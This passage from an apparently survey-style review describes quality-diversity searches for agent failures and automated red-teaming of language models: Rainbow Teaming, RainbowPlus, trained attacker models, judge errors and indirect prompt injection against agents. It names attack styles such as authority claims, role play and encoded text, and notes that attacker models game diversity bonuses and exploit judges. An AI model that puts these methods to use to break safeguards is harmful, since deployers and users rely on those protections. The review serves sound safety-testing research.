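| Held back from CMA-ES alone | 27.9 → 29.8 | 45.8 → 75.8 | 55.0 → 58.0 |
| Held back from Q-DEG | 54.8 → 56.1 | 47.2 → 69.1 | 38.0 → 81.8 |

Before retraining, the models failed in 45, 53 and 62 per cent of attempts in Q-DEG's environments. Retraining more than doubled π₀.₅'s success rate there but hardly helped π₀-FAST, and all three models became slightly worse at the standard tasks. Retraining on the other methods' environments usually reduced performance on the standard tasks more. In the worst case, retraining on environments produced by random variation cut π₀-FAST's success rate on the standard tasks to 68.6 per cent.

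π₀.₅ did better on three of the four test sets after retraining on environments from Q-DEG than after retraining on those from CMA-ES alone. The exception was the set of held-back environments from CMA-ES alone, where it succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts after retraining with Q-DEG and 69 per cent after retraining with CMA-ES alone. The held-back environments come from the same searches against the original models as the retraining environments, so these figures don't show how many new failures a fresh search would find in a retrained model.

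### Predicting failures to save simulator runs

One MADRID run took about eight and a half days, mostly because the search has to play out every situation it considers. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of those trials with predictions from a world model, a network that learns how a situation changes from one step to the next. The model is trained on the log of the target's training, so training it needs no extra simulator runs. The model also learns to predict the target's actions, when an episode will end and whether it will end in failure.

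Given a new situation c, DreamTest predicts K complete episodes and scores the situation by

s(c) = the average over K episodes of Σₜ P(episode ends at step t) × predicted failure at step t

Suppose a predicted episode has a 20 per cent chance of ending early, with a failure prediction of 0.1, and an 80 per cent chance of ending later, with a failure prediction of 0.9. Its score is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. The search can score thousands of situations this way and run only 50 in the simulator to check whether the target really fails.

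Xu and colleagues tested agents that park a car, keep a simulated humanoid upright and drive a car called DonkeyCar from camera images. They compared DreamTest with predictors that predict a pass or a fail directly from the situation. The table gives the number of new failures among the 50 simulator runs, averaged over ten models of each type, with the best search algorithm for each.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
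|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The differences are statistically significant for parking and DonkeyCar but not for the humanoid. Testing random situations found fewer than one new failure on parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four on the humanoid.

DreamTest has no archive with cells, so Xu and colleagues measured the variety of failures afterwards. They clustered the failures by the parked car's path, the height of the humanoid's torso and DonkeyCar's distance from the centre of the road. A method covers a cluster if at least one of its failures falls there. The number of clusters is arbitrary and could favour one method, so they repeated the count for every number of clusters from 2 to 40. When the search simply ranked 3,000 random situations and tested the top 50, DreamTest covered the most clusters for parking and the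 humanoid at almost every number. For DonkeyCar, several other predictors covered more when there were few clusters, and DreamTest covered the most when there were many.

Accurate predictions could also keep the search close to known crashes. One search algorithm starts from failures in the training log and mutates them towards higher predicted failure. With DreamTest on DonkeyCar, this produced 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 of them were exact repeats of crashes already in the log. The 3.8 new failures covered 1.1 clusters on average, compared with 12.2 new failures and 4.8 clusters from ranking random roads. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model located the dangerous region around a known crash so precisely that the search never left it. Less accurate predictors gave noisier scores, which may have helped the search leave that region and find other crashes.

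A grid of cells would limit this problem, because 33 copies of one crash can occupy only one cell. The study also shows why a raw count of failures is a poor measure of a test. An earlier evaluation that counted every failure would have recorded nearly 37 for this search.

Old records can also mislead because they include failures from throughout training, which the finished agent may no longer repeat. When Xu and colleagues reran recorded parking situations with the final agent, 71 former failures passed and 20 former passes failed, so the failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent.

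### When both sides change

MADRID, Q-DEG and DreamTest all search against a fixed target. Once a developer retrains that target, the old archive may no longer describe its weaknesses. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, let both sides of a contest evolve in turn. Their algorithm, GAME, works as follows:

1. Draw a set of random strategies for the Blue side and hold them fixed.
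2. Search for Red strategies that beat them, with a separate archive for each Blue opponent.
3. Pool the Red elites, group them by behaviour and take the best of each group.
4. Hold these fixed, search for Blue strategies that beat them, and continue to alternate.

In a simulated battle game, one of three runs developed a clear arms race. Over 16 generations, the share of Red strategies that attacked the weakest enemy archer rose from 0 to 40 per cent, while the share of Blue strategies that healed archers rose from 1 to 30 per cent. If Blue's strategies had been fixed, the search could have found Red's attack but not Blue's response to it.

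Anne and colleagues compared GAME with one-sided searches in two other games. In a wrestling contest between soft robots, the one-sided search tested robots against random opponents, most of them slow. It produced slow winners, because a robot gains nothing from being faster than it needs to be. GAME's robots were faster and did significantly better in a tournament, but they covered 38.8 per cent of the behaviour space, compared with 42.5 per cent for the one-sided search. In a card game, GAME's decks beat those of the one-sided search in seven of ten comparisons, with no significant difference in the rest, but their coverage was about half as high. GAME had to divide 1,000 cells among 50 opponents, leaving 20 for each.

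Coverage and fitness are also harder to interpret when both sides evolve. A high score may only mean that the opponent was weak, and all the variety in a set of contests may come from one side. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* therefore plays the final strategies of every method against one another and proposes six measures based on the results. One of them, expertise, shows whether a set has an answer to every opponent:

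expertise = the minimum over opponents of (the best result any member of the set achieves against that opponent)

Results range from 0 to 1, and a result above 0.5 is a win. If a set's expertise is above 0.5, each opponent in the tournament loses to at least one strategy in the set. A set of fifty strategies that all lose to the same opponent scores below 0.5, even if the strategies look varied.

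The study also changes how GAME chooses its next opponents. The new method ranks the current opponents by how well each elite does against them and groups elites with similar rankings, whereas the original grouped elites by what a contest looks like. In a game of cat and mouse, two cats that find the same mice easy and the same mice hard are grouped together, even if they move differently. This change raised the cats' median expertise from 0.47 to 0.81. A single mouse could typically escape every cat in the set produced by the original method, but it took two mice to do so with the new one. The mice's median expertise rose only from 0.53 to 0.55, and in Pong the measure did not change. The new method also needs many more contests, because every elite has to play every current opponent.

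A two-sided search does not test any particular system, but an engineer can use its final collection as opponents for a system they want to test. These opponents will be stronger than those from a search against a fixed weak side, though perhaps less varied.

### Real weaknesses or impossible situations?

A failure is uninformative if no policy could have avoided it, or if the situation would never occur. The studies check whether failures were avoidable more thoroughly than whether the situations would ever occur.

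In MADRID, high estimated regret usually means that a reference policy got a better result than TiZero from the same starting position, so TiZero's failure was avoidable. If a position has a good solution that none of the 51 reference policies can find, its estimated regret is low and the search misses it. Since 48 of these policies are earlier versions of TiZero, they may well have the same weaknesses.

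Q-DEG sets the failure rate to 0 if the target itself fails all four attempts, so the highest possible value is 0.75. This excludes impossible scenes, but also solvable ones that the model always gets wrong, which may be its most serious weaknesses. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all four attempts about 66 per cent of the time, so the search will usually score that scene as harmless. The rule makes sense for retraining, since the method needs a success to imitate. An engineer who only wants to find failures could score regret against a second robot model instead.

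Without a rule like this, a search can easily drift into scenes where the models have little chance of succeeding. The Q-DEG researchers also tried drawing every setting evenly from its full permitted range. The models then failed so consistently that, out of 800 environments, the average number that met the requirement was 0 for π₀-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π₀.₅.

DreamTest confirms each failure in the simulator but doesn't check whether a better agent would have succeeded. This matters most for the humanoid, whose starting pose largely determines whether it stays upright. Some of the humanoid's 21.5 new failures may start from poses in which any controller would fall.

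None of these checks measures how likely a situation is. MADRID starts with players placed at random on the pitch and then shifts them, so it can return formations that no match would produce. Q-DEG's repair program keeps each scene consistent with its instruction, but the scene can still have lighting that no kitchen has. Requiring scenes to pass checks may also narrow the search. *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns that repeated revision may favour layouts that are easier to verify, although nobody has yet measured this effect in its system.

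In a two-sided search, all the strategies obey the rules of the game, but the simulator can still distort them. In Anne and colleagues' card game, a simple program played the decks greedily and ignored combinations of cards. The decks that evolved contained at least 26 creature cards out of 30, whereas a deck with the same mix as the available cards would have about 20. These decks exploit the way the program plays, and might do poorly if a skilled person played them.

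The Q-DEG researchers built simulated copies of two bowl-grasping tasks, retrained a model on the difficult environments they found, and ran it on a real robot arm 20 times per task. With the retrained model, the arm moved to the correct bowl more consistently than with the original, which often reached for an empty part of the table. This is evidence that the retraining transfers to a real robot, but the trials did not recreate the scenes where the model had failed in simulation. According to *HolidayFactory 1.0*, researchers have yet to test exhaustively whether a policy's performance across generated scenes predicts its real-world performance.

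## How are diverse collections of prompts used to test language models?

MADRID can create a new football position by shifting a few coordinates, but random changes to a written prompt mostly produce gibberish. Searches over prompts therefore use a language model to rewrite them. They also need a way to score the replies. A football simulator records goals automatically, but a person or program has to read a reply to decide whether it is harmful. Most searches use another model for this, so the archive's value depends heavily on how accurate that model's judgments are.

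### A grid of risks and attack styles

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to apply QD search to attacks on language models. Their grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search works as follows:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random, then pick a different cell to write for, favouring cells without an effective prompt.
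2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt twice, once to fit the new cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style.
3. Discard the new prompt if it is too similar to the one it came from.
4. Send it to the target model and record the reply.
5. Ask a judge, also a language model, whether this reply is less safe than the reply to the prompt already in the cell. Repeat the question with the replies in the opposite order and take the majority verdict.
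6. Keep the prompt that drew the less safe reply, and return to step 1.

Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell first and then asks the rewriting model for a prompt to fit it, whereas ordinary MAP-Elites creates an offspring and then measures which cell it belongs in. Choosing the cell first avoids relying on an inaccurate classifier and stops the rewriting model from leaving out whole categories. However, a cell's label describes the prompt that the program requested, which may differ from the prompt it received.

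The categories also overlap, so slight variations on one effective prompt could fill many cells. The similarity filter in step 3 limits this. It uses BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and rejects about 24 per cent of the rewritten prompts. Removing the filter raised the share of archived prompts that drew an unsafe reply from Llama 2-chat 7B from 92 to 99 per cent, but it also raised similarity within the archive from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting filled cells would not reveal this loss of variety.

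After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92 per cent of the archived prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 per cent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four are small open models from 2023 and 2024. Because these prompts had survived selection, the percentages show how much of the grid the search could fill with working attacks, not how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

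The search did better than two simpler ones, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. An attack that works for one risk can therefore help the search find an attack for another. Attacks carried over less reliably between models. Prompts found against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2-chat 7B 1 per cent of the time, while those found against Vicuna 7B worked on Mistral 7B 93 per cent of the time.

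### Training on the archive

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the prompts to make a model safer. They built 15 archives containing 1,500 prompts in total against Llama 2-chat 7B, and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the archives. On the 300 prompts from the other three, the attack success rate fell from 92 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point.

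The researchers then repeated the whole search on the retrained model, and 39 per cent of the prompts in the new archive worked. The 300 held-back prompts had come from the same search as the training data, like the held-back environments in the Q-DEG experiments, so 39 per cent is the better estimate of how vulnerable the retrained model still was to this method.

### Keeping several prompts in each cell

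Rainbow Teaming discards an effective prompt if a slightly more effective one lands in the same cell, just as the four-cell corridor grid discarded H because of B. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, let each cell hold any number of prompts. Comparing replies in pairs then becomes expensive, because checking 20 new prompts against 100 stored ones would take 2,000 comparisons. RainbowPlus instead scores each prompt x separately:

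f(x) = the probability that the judge labels the target's reply to x unsafe

It adds every new prompt that scores above 0.6, after removing those that are too alike.

In 1,000 rounds with Ministral 8B as the target, RainbowPlus produced 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues report about the same diversity for both methods, but they measured it on a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best prompt in each cell. It is therefore unclear whether the hundred or so prompts that share a cell differ usefully from one another.

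The researchers also tested RainbowPlus on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Across 12 target models, it succeeded on an average of 81.1 per cent of requests, against 77.2 per cent for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest competing method, and took about a ninth of the time. Ten of the targets were small open models, and the two closed models were much harder to attack. On one of the closed models, GPT-4.1 Nano, RainbowPlus succeeded on only 6.0 per cent of requests, compared with 20.5 per cent for AutoDAN-Turbo. This comparison allowed only 400 rounds, so RainbowPlus had little time to build on earlier prompts.

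The prompts in a full grid may still rely mainly on one method of attack. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) found that the most frequent keywords in RainbowPlus's successful prompts mostly related to one style, historical scenarios. When the rewriting model took on the personas of red-teaming experts, its success rate was 0.16, about 45 per cent higher than RainbowPlus's, and its prompts were more diverse on all three measures.

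### Mapping where three models fail

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses two continuous scales instead of categories. One measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other how much authority the writer claims. A language model places each new prompt on both scales, and a 25 × 25 grid divides the space into 625 cells. The quality score, called Alignment Deviation, is the highest score that two judge models give the reply in any of ten categories of harm. It runs from 0 to 1, and a cell counts as harmful if its best prompt scores above 0.5.

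The researchers started from 100 prompts and ran MAP-Elites for 15,000 queries on each of three target models: Meta's Llama-3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 63.04% | 36.32% | 72.32% |
| Harmful cells | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
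| QD-score | 366.9 | 165.8 | 213.2 |

Llama-3-8B gave harmful replies in almost every part of the grid the search reached. GPT-OSS-20B's harmful cells were more scattered, and a small change in a request's framing could turn a safe reply into a harmful one. The grid sorts prompts only by framing, so the 370 harmful cells for Llama-3-8B could include many versions of the same harmful request.

GPT-5-Mini has no harmful cells but still has a higher QD-score than GPT-OSS-20B, because high coverage can make up for low quality in this score. According to the text of the paper, GPT-5-Mini has the lowest QD-score of the three models, but the paper's table contradicts this.

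Every method that Munshi and colleagues tried on GPT-5-Mini peaked at exactly 0.50. They interpret this maximum as a sign of strong alignment, but the identical peaks suggest that the scoring may set the limit. The score gives equal weight to the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and to their confidence. If high confidence that a reply is safe raises the score, a plain refusal would get about 0.5. The average of 0.47 would then not mean that the replies were moderately harmful, though the count of zero harmful cells could still be right.

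MAP-Elites found more harmful cells than PAIR on both GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3-8B, but it did not always cover more cells overall. In PAIR, an attacking model repeatedly refines a prompt to achieve one goal, with no archive to encourage variety. With the same number of queries on GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR covered 63.20 per cent of the cells and MAP-Elites covered 36.32 per cent. However, only 73 of PAIR's 395 filled cells were harmful, compared with 146 of 227 for MAP-Elites. On Llama-3-8B, the two methods had similar coverage, and MAP-Elites found 370 harmful cells to PAIR's 291.

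At least one figure in the comparison must be wrong. The paper reports that GCG, which uses a model's internal gradients to construct attacks, found 173 harmful cells on Llama-3-8B but covered only 7.20 per cent of the map, or 45 cells. The maps may also vary from run to run. In a smaller experiment with 3,000 queries per model, Mistral Large 3 averaged 146 harmful cells over three runs, with a standard deviation of 77.

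### Do defences remove the harmful regions?

Munshi and colleagues then placed three defences, one at a time, in front of Llama-3-8B. One filtered out unusual text, one paraphrased each prompt, and one rewrote prompts according to a set of principles. Between 89 and 94 per cent of the filled cells were still harmful, so the researchers conclude that such defences can shift harmful regions but can't eliminate them.

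That percentage does not reflect the large drop in filled cells. With the rewriting defence, coverage fell from 63.0 to 18.7 per cent, so the number of harmful cells dropped from 370 to about 107. Only 27.3 per cent of the original harmful cells remained harmful. The cells that became empty are not necessarily safe, but the rewriting clearly made harmful prompts harder to find.

The researchers support their conclusion with a mathematical bound on the harm score f after a defence D has changed a prompt x:

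f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L × K × dist(x, Z)

Here τ is the threshold of 0.5, and Z is the set of safe prompts, which the defence must leave unchanged. L limits how quickly the harm score can change between similar prompts, and K does the same for the defence's output. A harmful prompt that is very close to a safe one must therefore stay close to it after the defence, so its score can't fall far below the threshold.

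This bound is weak in practice. The researchers estimate L at 6.75 and K at 13 or more, depending on the defence. With these values, the right-hand side is negative for any prompt more than about 0.006 from the safe set, so every harm score beyond that distance satisfies the bound automatically. If distance refers to position on the grid, where a cell is 0.04 wide, the bound does not limit how far a defence could reduce the scores of most harmful prompts. The finding that no prompt violated the bound is therefore little evidence that harmful regions must survive a defence.

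### Letting groups form during the search

A fixed grid has no separate place for a type of attack that its designer didn't anticipate. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, let groups of prompts form as the search proceeds. Their program, ToxSearch-S, measures the distance between prompts u and v as

d(u, v) = 0.7 × difference in meaning + 0.3 × difference in the replies' toxicity

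To compare meanings, it uses a neural network to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. To compare toxicity, it uses eight scores from Perspective API, a Google service that rates text for insults, threats and similar content.

The leader of each group is the prompt with the most toxic reply. A new prompt joins the group with the nearest leader if the distance between them is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve, where five or more similar prompts can form a new group. Each group keeps its 25 best prompts. If a group supplies parents seven times without improving its best score, the search stops choosing parents from it.

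At the start of the search, these groups mostly reflect what the prompts are about. The median difference between pairs of the 100 starting prompts was 0.434 in meaning but only 0.022 in toxicity. With weights of 0.7 for meaning and 0.3 for toxicity, meaning contributes about 0.30 to a typical distance and toxicity less than 0.01. The weights still have a large effect, because giving more weight to toxicity shrinks most distances while the limit stays at 0.25. The program sorted 44 of the starting prompts into seven groups with these weights, and 88 into ten groups with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

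Shelar and Desell compared ToxSearch-S with RainbowPlus and with ToxSearch, an earlier version that has no groups. They ran each method seven times against Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 evaluations per run. The highest toxicity reached did not differ significantly between methods. Their preliminary paper, *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026), had reported peak toxicity of about 0.73 with groups and 0.47 without, an advantage that the later comparison did not reproduce.

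The method that found more variety depended on the measure. Among the 50 most toxic prompts from each run, those from RainbowPlus were farther apart on average, but those from ToxSearch-S formed more separate clusters. Having more clusters is probably more useful to an engineer who wants distinct weaknesses to investigate.

The number of groups also depended on how the program was run. Using four parallel workers instead of a single process cut the running time by more than two-thirds and raised the median number of groups from 19 to 40, with the same number of evaluations and no reliable increase in toxicity. Since the target model was the same, the number of groups is a poor estimate of how many separate weaknesses it has.

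### When the judge is wrong

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, used a very simple judge that searches each reply for phrases typical of a refusal, so a reply without them can count as compliance. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells in a grid that combined six attack strategies, six ways of encoding text and six ranges of prompt length. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best attacks scored 0.8 against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while no attack scored above 0.4, the value for an ambiguous reply, against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

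A reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still be harmless. Mitra deliberately used a placeholder request that named no specific harm, so even a compliant reply might have given an attacker nothing useful. The most successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini also used encoded text, and a model that decoded it incorrectly and answered with nonsense could count as having complied.

MAP-Elites tends to keep the judge's mistakes, just as it tends to keep lucky evaluations. The search tried about 900 prompts per commercial model, or roughly 25 for every filled cell. Suppose a judge mistakes 5 per cent of failed attacks for successes, and its errors are independent. If all 25 attacks in a cell fail, there is still about a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) that the judge will count at least one as a success. If that false success has the maximum score, no genuine attack can replace it.

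Mitra checked 50 randomly chosen replies by hand and estimated that the judge had misclassified about 12 per cent. Most of these errors were ambiguous replies scored as refusals, and none were refusals scored as compliance. This is somewhat reassuring, but a judge with the 5 per cent error rate above would make no such errors in 50 replies at least 8 per cent of the time. The sample also came from all the replies, while false successes collect in the archive. Mitra acknowledges that the judge also can't distinguish seriously harmful compliance from trivial compliance.

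Trained classifiers make mistakes too. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a study of trained attackers, includes an example in which Llama 2, asked whether a cat is a good friend, politely replied that cats can't be friends with humans. A classifier put the probability that this reply was toxic at 0.9871. Classifiers can also miss real harm. When Munshi and colleagues replaced their quality score with a toxicity classifier's, the number of harmful cells fell from 370 to 288 on Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 on GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier often missed harmful information delivered in a neutral or technical tone.

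A search can exploit a judge's errors. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version of Rainbow Teaming that replaced the pairwise judge with a score from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The resulting prompts scored better with Llama Guard but worse with GPT-4. In a separate cybersecurity test, an automatic judge counted every archived prompt as a success, while human experts confirmed between 80 and 94 per cent, depending on the target.

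People don't always agree on what is harmful either. When four of the Rainbow Teaming researchers labelled 100 replies, they agreed with one another 83 per cent of the time and with GPT-4 81 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was therefore a reasonable substitute for one of these annotators. RainbowPlus has a less independent check, because it uses a small Llama Guard model during the search and a larger one for the final evaluation, and the two may make some of the same errors. An engineer could reduce this risk by sending each archived prompt to the target several more times and having both a different judge model and some people assess the new replies.

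### Searching for kinds of ordinary query

Attack prompts show what a determined user could make a model do. A developer may also want to know when the model will behave badly towards someone who isn't attacking it. To find such cases, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of query instead of individual prompts. A category is a description in plain language, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

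This work from Anthropic's fellowship programme responds to two weaknesses in existing tests. Fixed sets of questions are too small to catch rare failures, and searches for individual prompts tend to find wording that no real user would repeat. A category that causes failures under many different wordings is more likely to matter once the model is in use.

The method uses one language model to generate categories and another to write queries that fit them. The researchers trained both on data from 1.4 million public queries, so that the results resemble what people really ask. For each of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", a reward model r scores how badly a reply y to a query x violates it. The score of a category c is the average over k = 16 queries:

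R(c) = (1/k) × [r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(xₖ, yₖ)]

One bad reply to an oddly worded query therefore has a limited effect on the score, but a systematic error in the reward model would still affect the whole category.

Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of searching. Category-Level RL trains the category generator with reinforcement learning to produce higher-scoring categories. It leaves the query generator unchanged, so the queries within a category stay varied and natural. Query-Category Iteration keeps the five highest-scoring queries found so far and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. It then samples new queries from parts of that description and from random categories, adds any that score highly enough, and repeats. Trying different parts of the description helps identify which features cause the failures.

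The researchers compared both methods with random sampling of categories, allowing each 102,400 queries to the target. The table shows the score of the best category found for GPT-4.1-Mini, averaged over three runs. Each principle has its own reward model, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Principle concerns | Random categories | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
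| AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both methods also beat random sampling on the other models and principles tested. Query-Category Iteration generally needed fewer queries to find high-scoring categories, but Category-Level RL often reached slightly higher scores eventually.

The queries in those comparisons were unrestricted, and many of the best categories resembled deliberate attacks. To find failures on innocent queries, Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gives the minimum score to any query that is too openly a request for bad behaviour. With the filter, they found that GPT-4.1-Mini often recommended illegal contraband when asked for useful items to have in prison. Claude Sonnet 4 produced sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often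 predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked for a timeline of the far future, and they report that this prediction was far more likely when the query was a request in Chinese for a sequential list.

Unlike Rainbow Teaming, this method has no archive that reserves space for different kinds of failure. Each run searches for the highest-scoring category, so a developer who wants a broad range of failures has to repeat the search with other principles or starting points.

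The category score also leaves out how often users send queries in that category. Suppose one query in a million belongs to a category, and a tenth of the replies to those queries violate a principle. A service that answers a billion queries would produce about 100 violations, but a test of 10,000 typical queries would probably contain no query from that category.

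## Can a set of trained attackers be kept diverse?

A prompt archive takes many rounds to fill, and a developer who wants to retrain a model may need thousands of attacks on hundreds of tasks. Many red-teaming systems therefore train a language model as an attacker, a policy that reads a task description and writes an attack for that task. After training, the attacker can also write attacks for tasks it was not trained on, but it tends to rely on only a few strategies.

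### Why training narrows an attacker

In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a group of attacks for each task, and the program tries them all on the target. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. GRPO, a common training method, converts each reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

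Suppose three of eight attacks succeed, two with a familiar strategy and one with a new one. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each success has an advantage of 1.29 and each failure −0.77. A success with the new strategy has the same advantage as one with the familiar strategy, but the familiar strategy is reinforced twice. It becomes more common in the next group and receives an even larger share of the positive advantage there. If all eight attacks eventually succeed with it, every advantage is zero, and the reward does not push the attacker towards any other strategy.

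OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained by self-play, through repeated contests with defending models. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, report that when OpenAI trained this attacker against one defender, it came to use only a narrow class of strategies. They also labelled the successful attacks of another trained attacker, Climbing the Hill, and found that more than 99 per cent included a claim of authority.

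### Earning a bonus for new wording

Developers often try to prevent this by paying a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones. The difficulty is in measuring the difference. Take these two sentences:

- My manager has already approved this.
- Head office signed off on it yesterday.

Two attacks can have no words in common and still use the same strategy, such as claiming that someone in authority has given permission. Suppose a successful attack scores 1, plus up to 0.5 for sharing few words with earlier attacks. Repeating the first attack word for word scores 1. The second attack scores 1.5, and so does a successful attack with a new strategy. If the familiar strategy works 80 per cent of the time and the new one 20 per cent, rewording the familiar one scores 1.2 on average and trying the new one scores 0.3.

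Comparing embeddings instead of words helps less than one might expect. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that task details, such as email addresses and account numbers, dominate the similarity between whole attacks. The same strategy can therefore look different when the task changes. The paper cites RL-Hammer, a trained attacker whose developers found that it earned diversity bonuses by changing letter case, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start.

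A second attacker, PISmith, gets a bonus for keeping its choice of the next word unpredictable. The program shrinks this bonus once enough attacks succeed, which may be just when the attacker has found a strategy to repeat.

Another training method, GFlowNets, aims to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. This keeps many wordings in use, but it doesn't balance the attacks across strategies. If one strategy has 900 equally successful wordings and another has 100, the first should account for 90 per cent of the attacks.

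### Requesting a behaviour

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, tell the attacker which kind of attack to write and reward it for complying. Their descriptor combines 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles, giving 154 cells. At each training step, the program draws a category c and a style s, and the attacker writes a prompt x. Its reward is

average over replies y of P(c | x, y) × P(s | x) × r(x, y)

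where r is a judge model's probability that the reply is unsafe. The other two terms are the probabilities, also from judge models, that the attack has the requested category and style.

Suppose an attack scores 0.9 for harm and 0.8 for the requested category. If it also scores 0.9 for the requested style, its reward is about 0.65. If the attacker instead falls back on a familiar style and scores 0.1 for the requested one, the reward is about 0.07. Repeating a known success therefore earns a high reward only when it matches the requested category and style.

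The method, QDRT, also uses four attackers instead of one. Each specialises in some of the styles, which the program initially assigns at random. Every 400 steps, the program checks which styles each attacker produces. It then reassigns the styles one at a time, going round the attackers and giving each the unassigned style it produces most often. Wang and colleagues divide the work by style because an attack style usually carries over easily from one risk category to another.

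A store with a separate section for each cell keeps earlier attacks available. Once a section is full, a new attack enters only if it scores higher for harm than the lowest-scoring attack there, which it replaces. About half of the training steps reuse stored attacks. For these steps, the program chooses a cell first and then an attack from it, so a rare style can keep appearing in training even when the attackers seldom produce it.

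The attackers were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In the main experiment, the researchers trained them against three open models, with five runs and the same number of evaluations per method. The table gives each method's coverage and its QD-score, with harm as the measure of quality.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 / 40% | 53.2 / 66% | 60.0 / 46% |
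| Starting model, before reinforcement learning | 52.2 / 60% | 51.9 / 69% | 80.0 / 73% |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 / 58% | 63.9 / 58% | 81.2 / 68% |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 / 74% | 77.0 / 75% | 101.3 / 80% |
| QDRT | 102.2 / 96% | 93.9 / 98% | 130.2 / 98% |

REINFORCE is a basic training method that rewards harm and penalises moving too far from the starting model. It raised the QD-score but reduced coverage on every target, as one would expect of an attacker that improves by narrowing its range of attacks.

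QDRT's advantage comes mostly from filling more cells. On Llama-3.1-8B, dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average harm of about 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets. QDRT's average is lower on Gemma-2-9B (0.62 against 0.67) and higher on Qwen2.5-7B (0.86 against 0.82).

Much of that coverage did not require reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues only fine-tuned an attacker on example attacks labelled with their category and style, it filled 75, 83 and 82 per cent of the cells on the three targets, at least as many as GFlowNets filled after reinforcement learning.

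The researchers tested the parts of QDRT separately on three smaller targets: GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Several attackers with the ordinary GFlowNets reward did better than one. Adding the store and rewarding the requested behaviour each helped further. The full method, which reassigns styles during training, did best.

Adding attackers modestly raised the score on Gemma-2-9B, from 91.3 with two attackers to 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight. Coverage was between 96 and 98 per cent. The researchers did not test the behaviour-based reward with only one attacker, so it is unclear how much specialisation adds once the program requests each style.

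Their attackers might also have learned the quirks of GPT-4.1, which judged attack styles during training. To check this, the researchers relabelled the finished attacks with a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. QDRT's scores fell by 2 to 13 points but stayed 18 to 26 points above GFlowNets'. The harm scores still came from Llama Guard 3, which had also supplied the reward, so the check did not correct for any of that model's mistakes that the attackers had learned to exploit.

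The researchers also tried the attacks found for Gemma-2-9B on five other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. QDRT's attacks transferred better than the other methods' did. None of these results measure variety inside a cell, where QDRT still rewards two paraphrases as much as two different ideas.

### Learning a dictionary of strategies

PIPETTE builds its list of strategies from the attacks that succeed during training. It tests language-model agents against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the agent reads while working for a user. It compares attacks in four steps:

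1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains in general terms how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. An embedding network converts each explanation into a list of numbers, and a program looks for a smaller set of components that can be combined to reproduce all the explanations.
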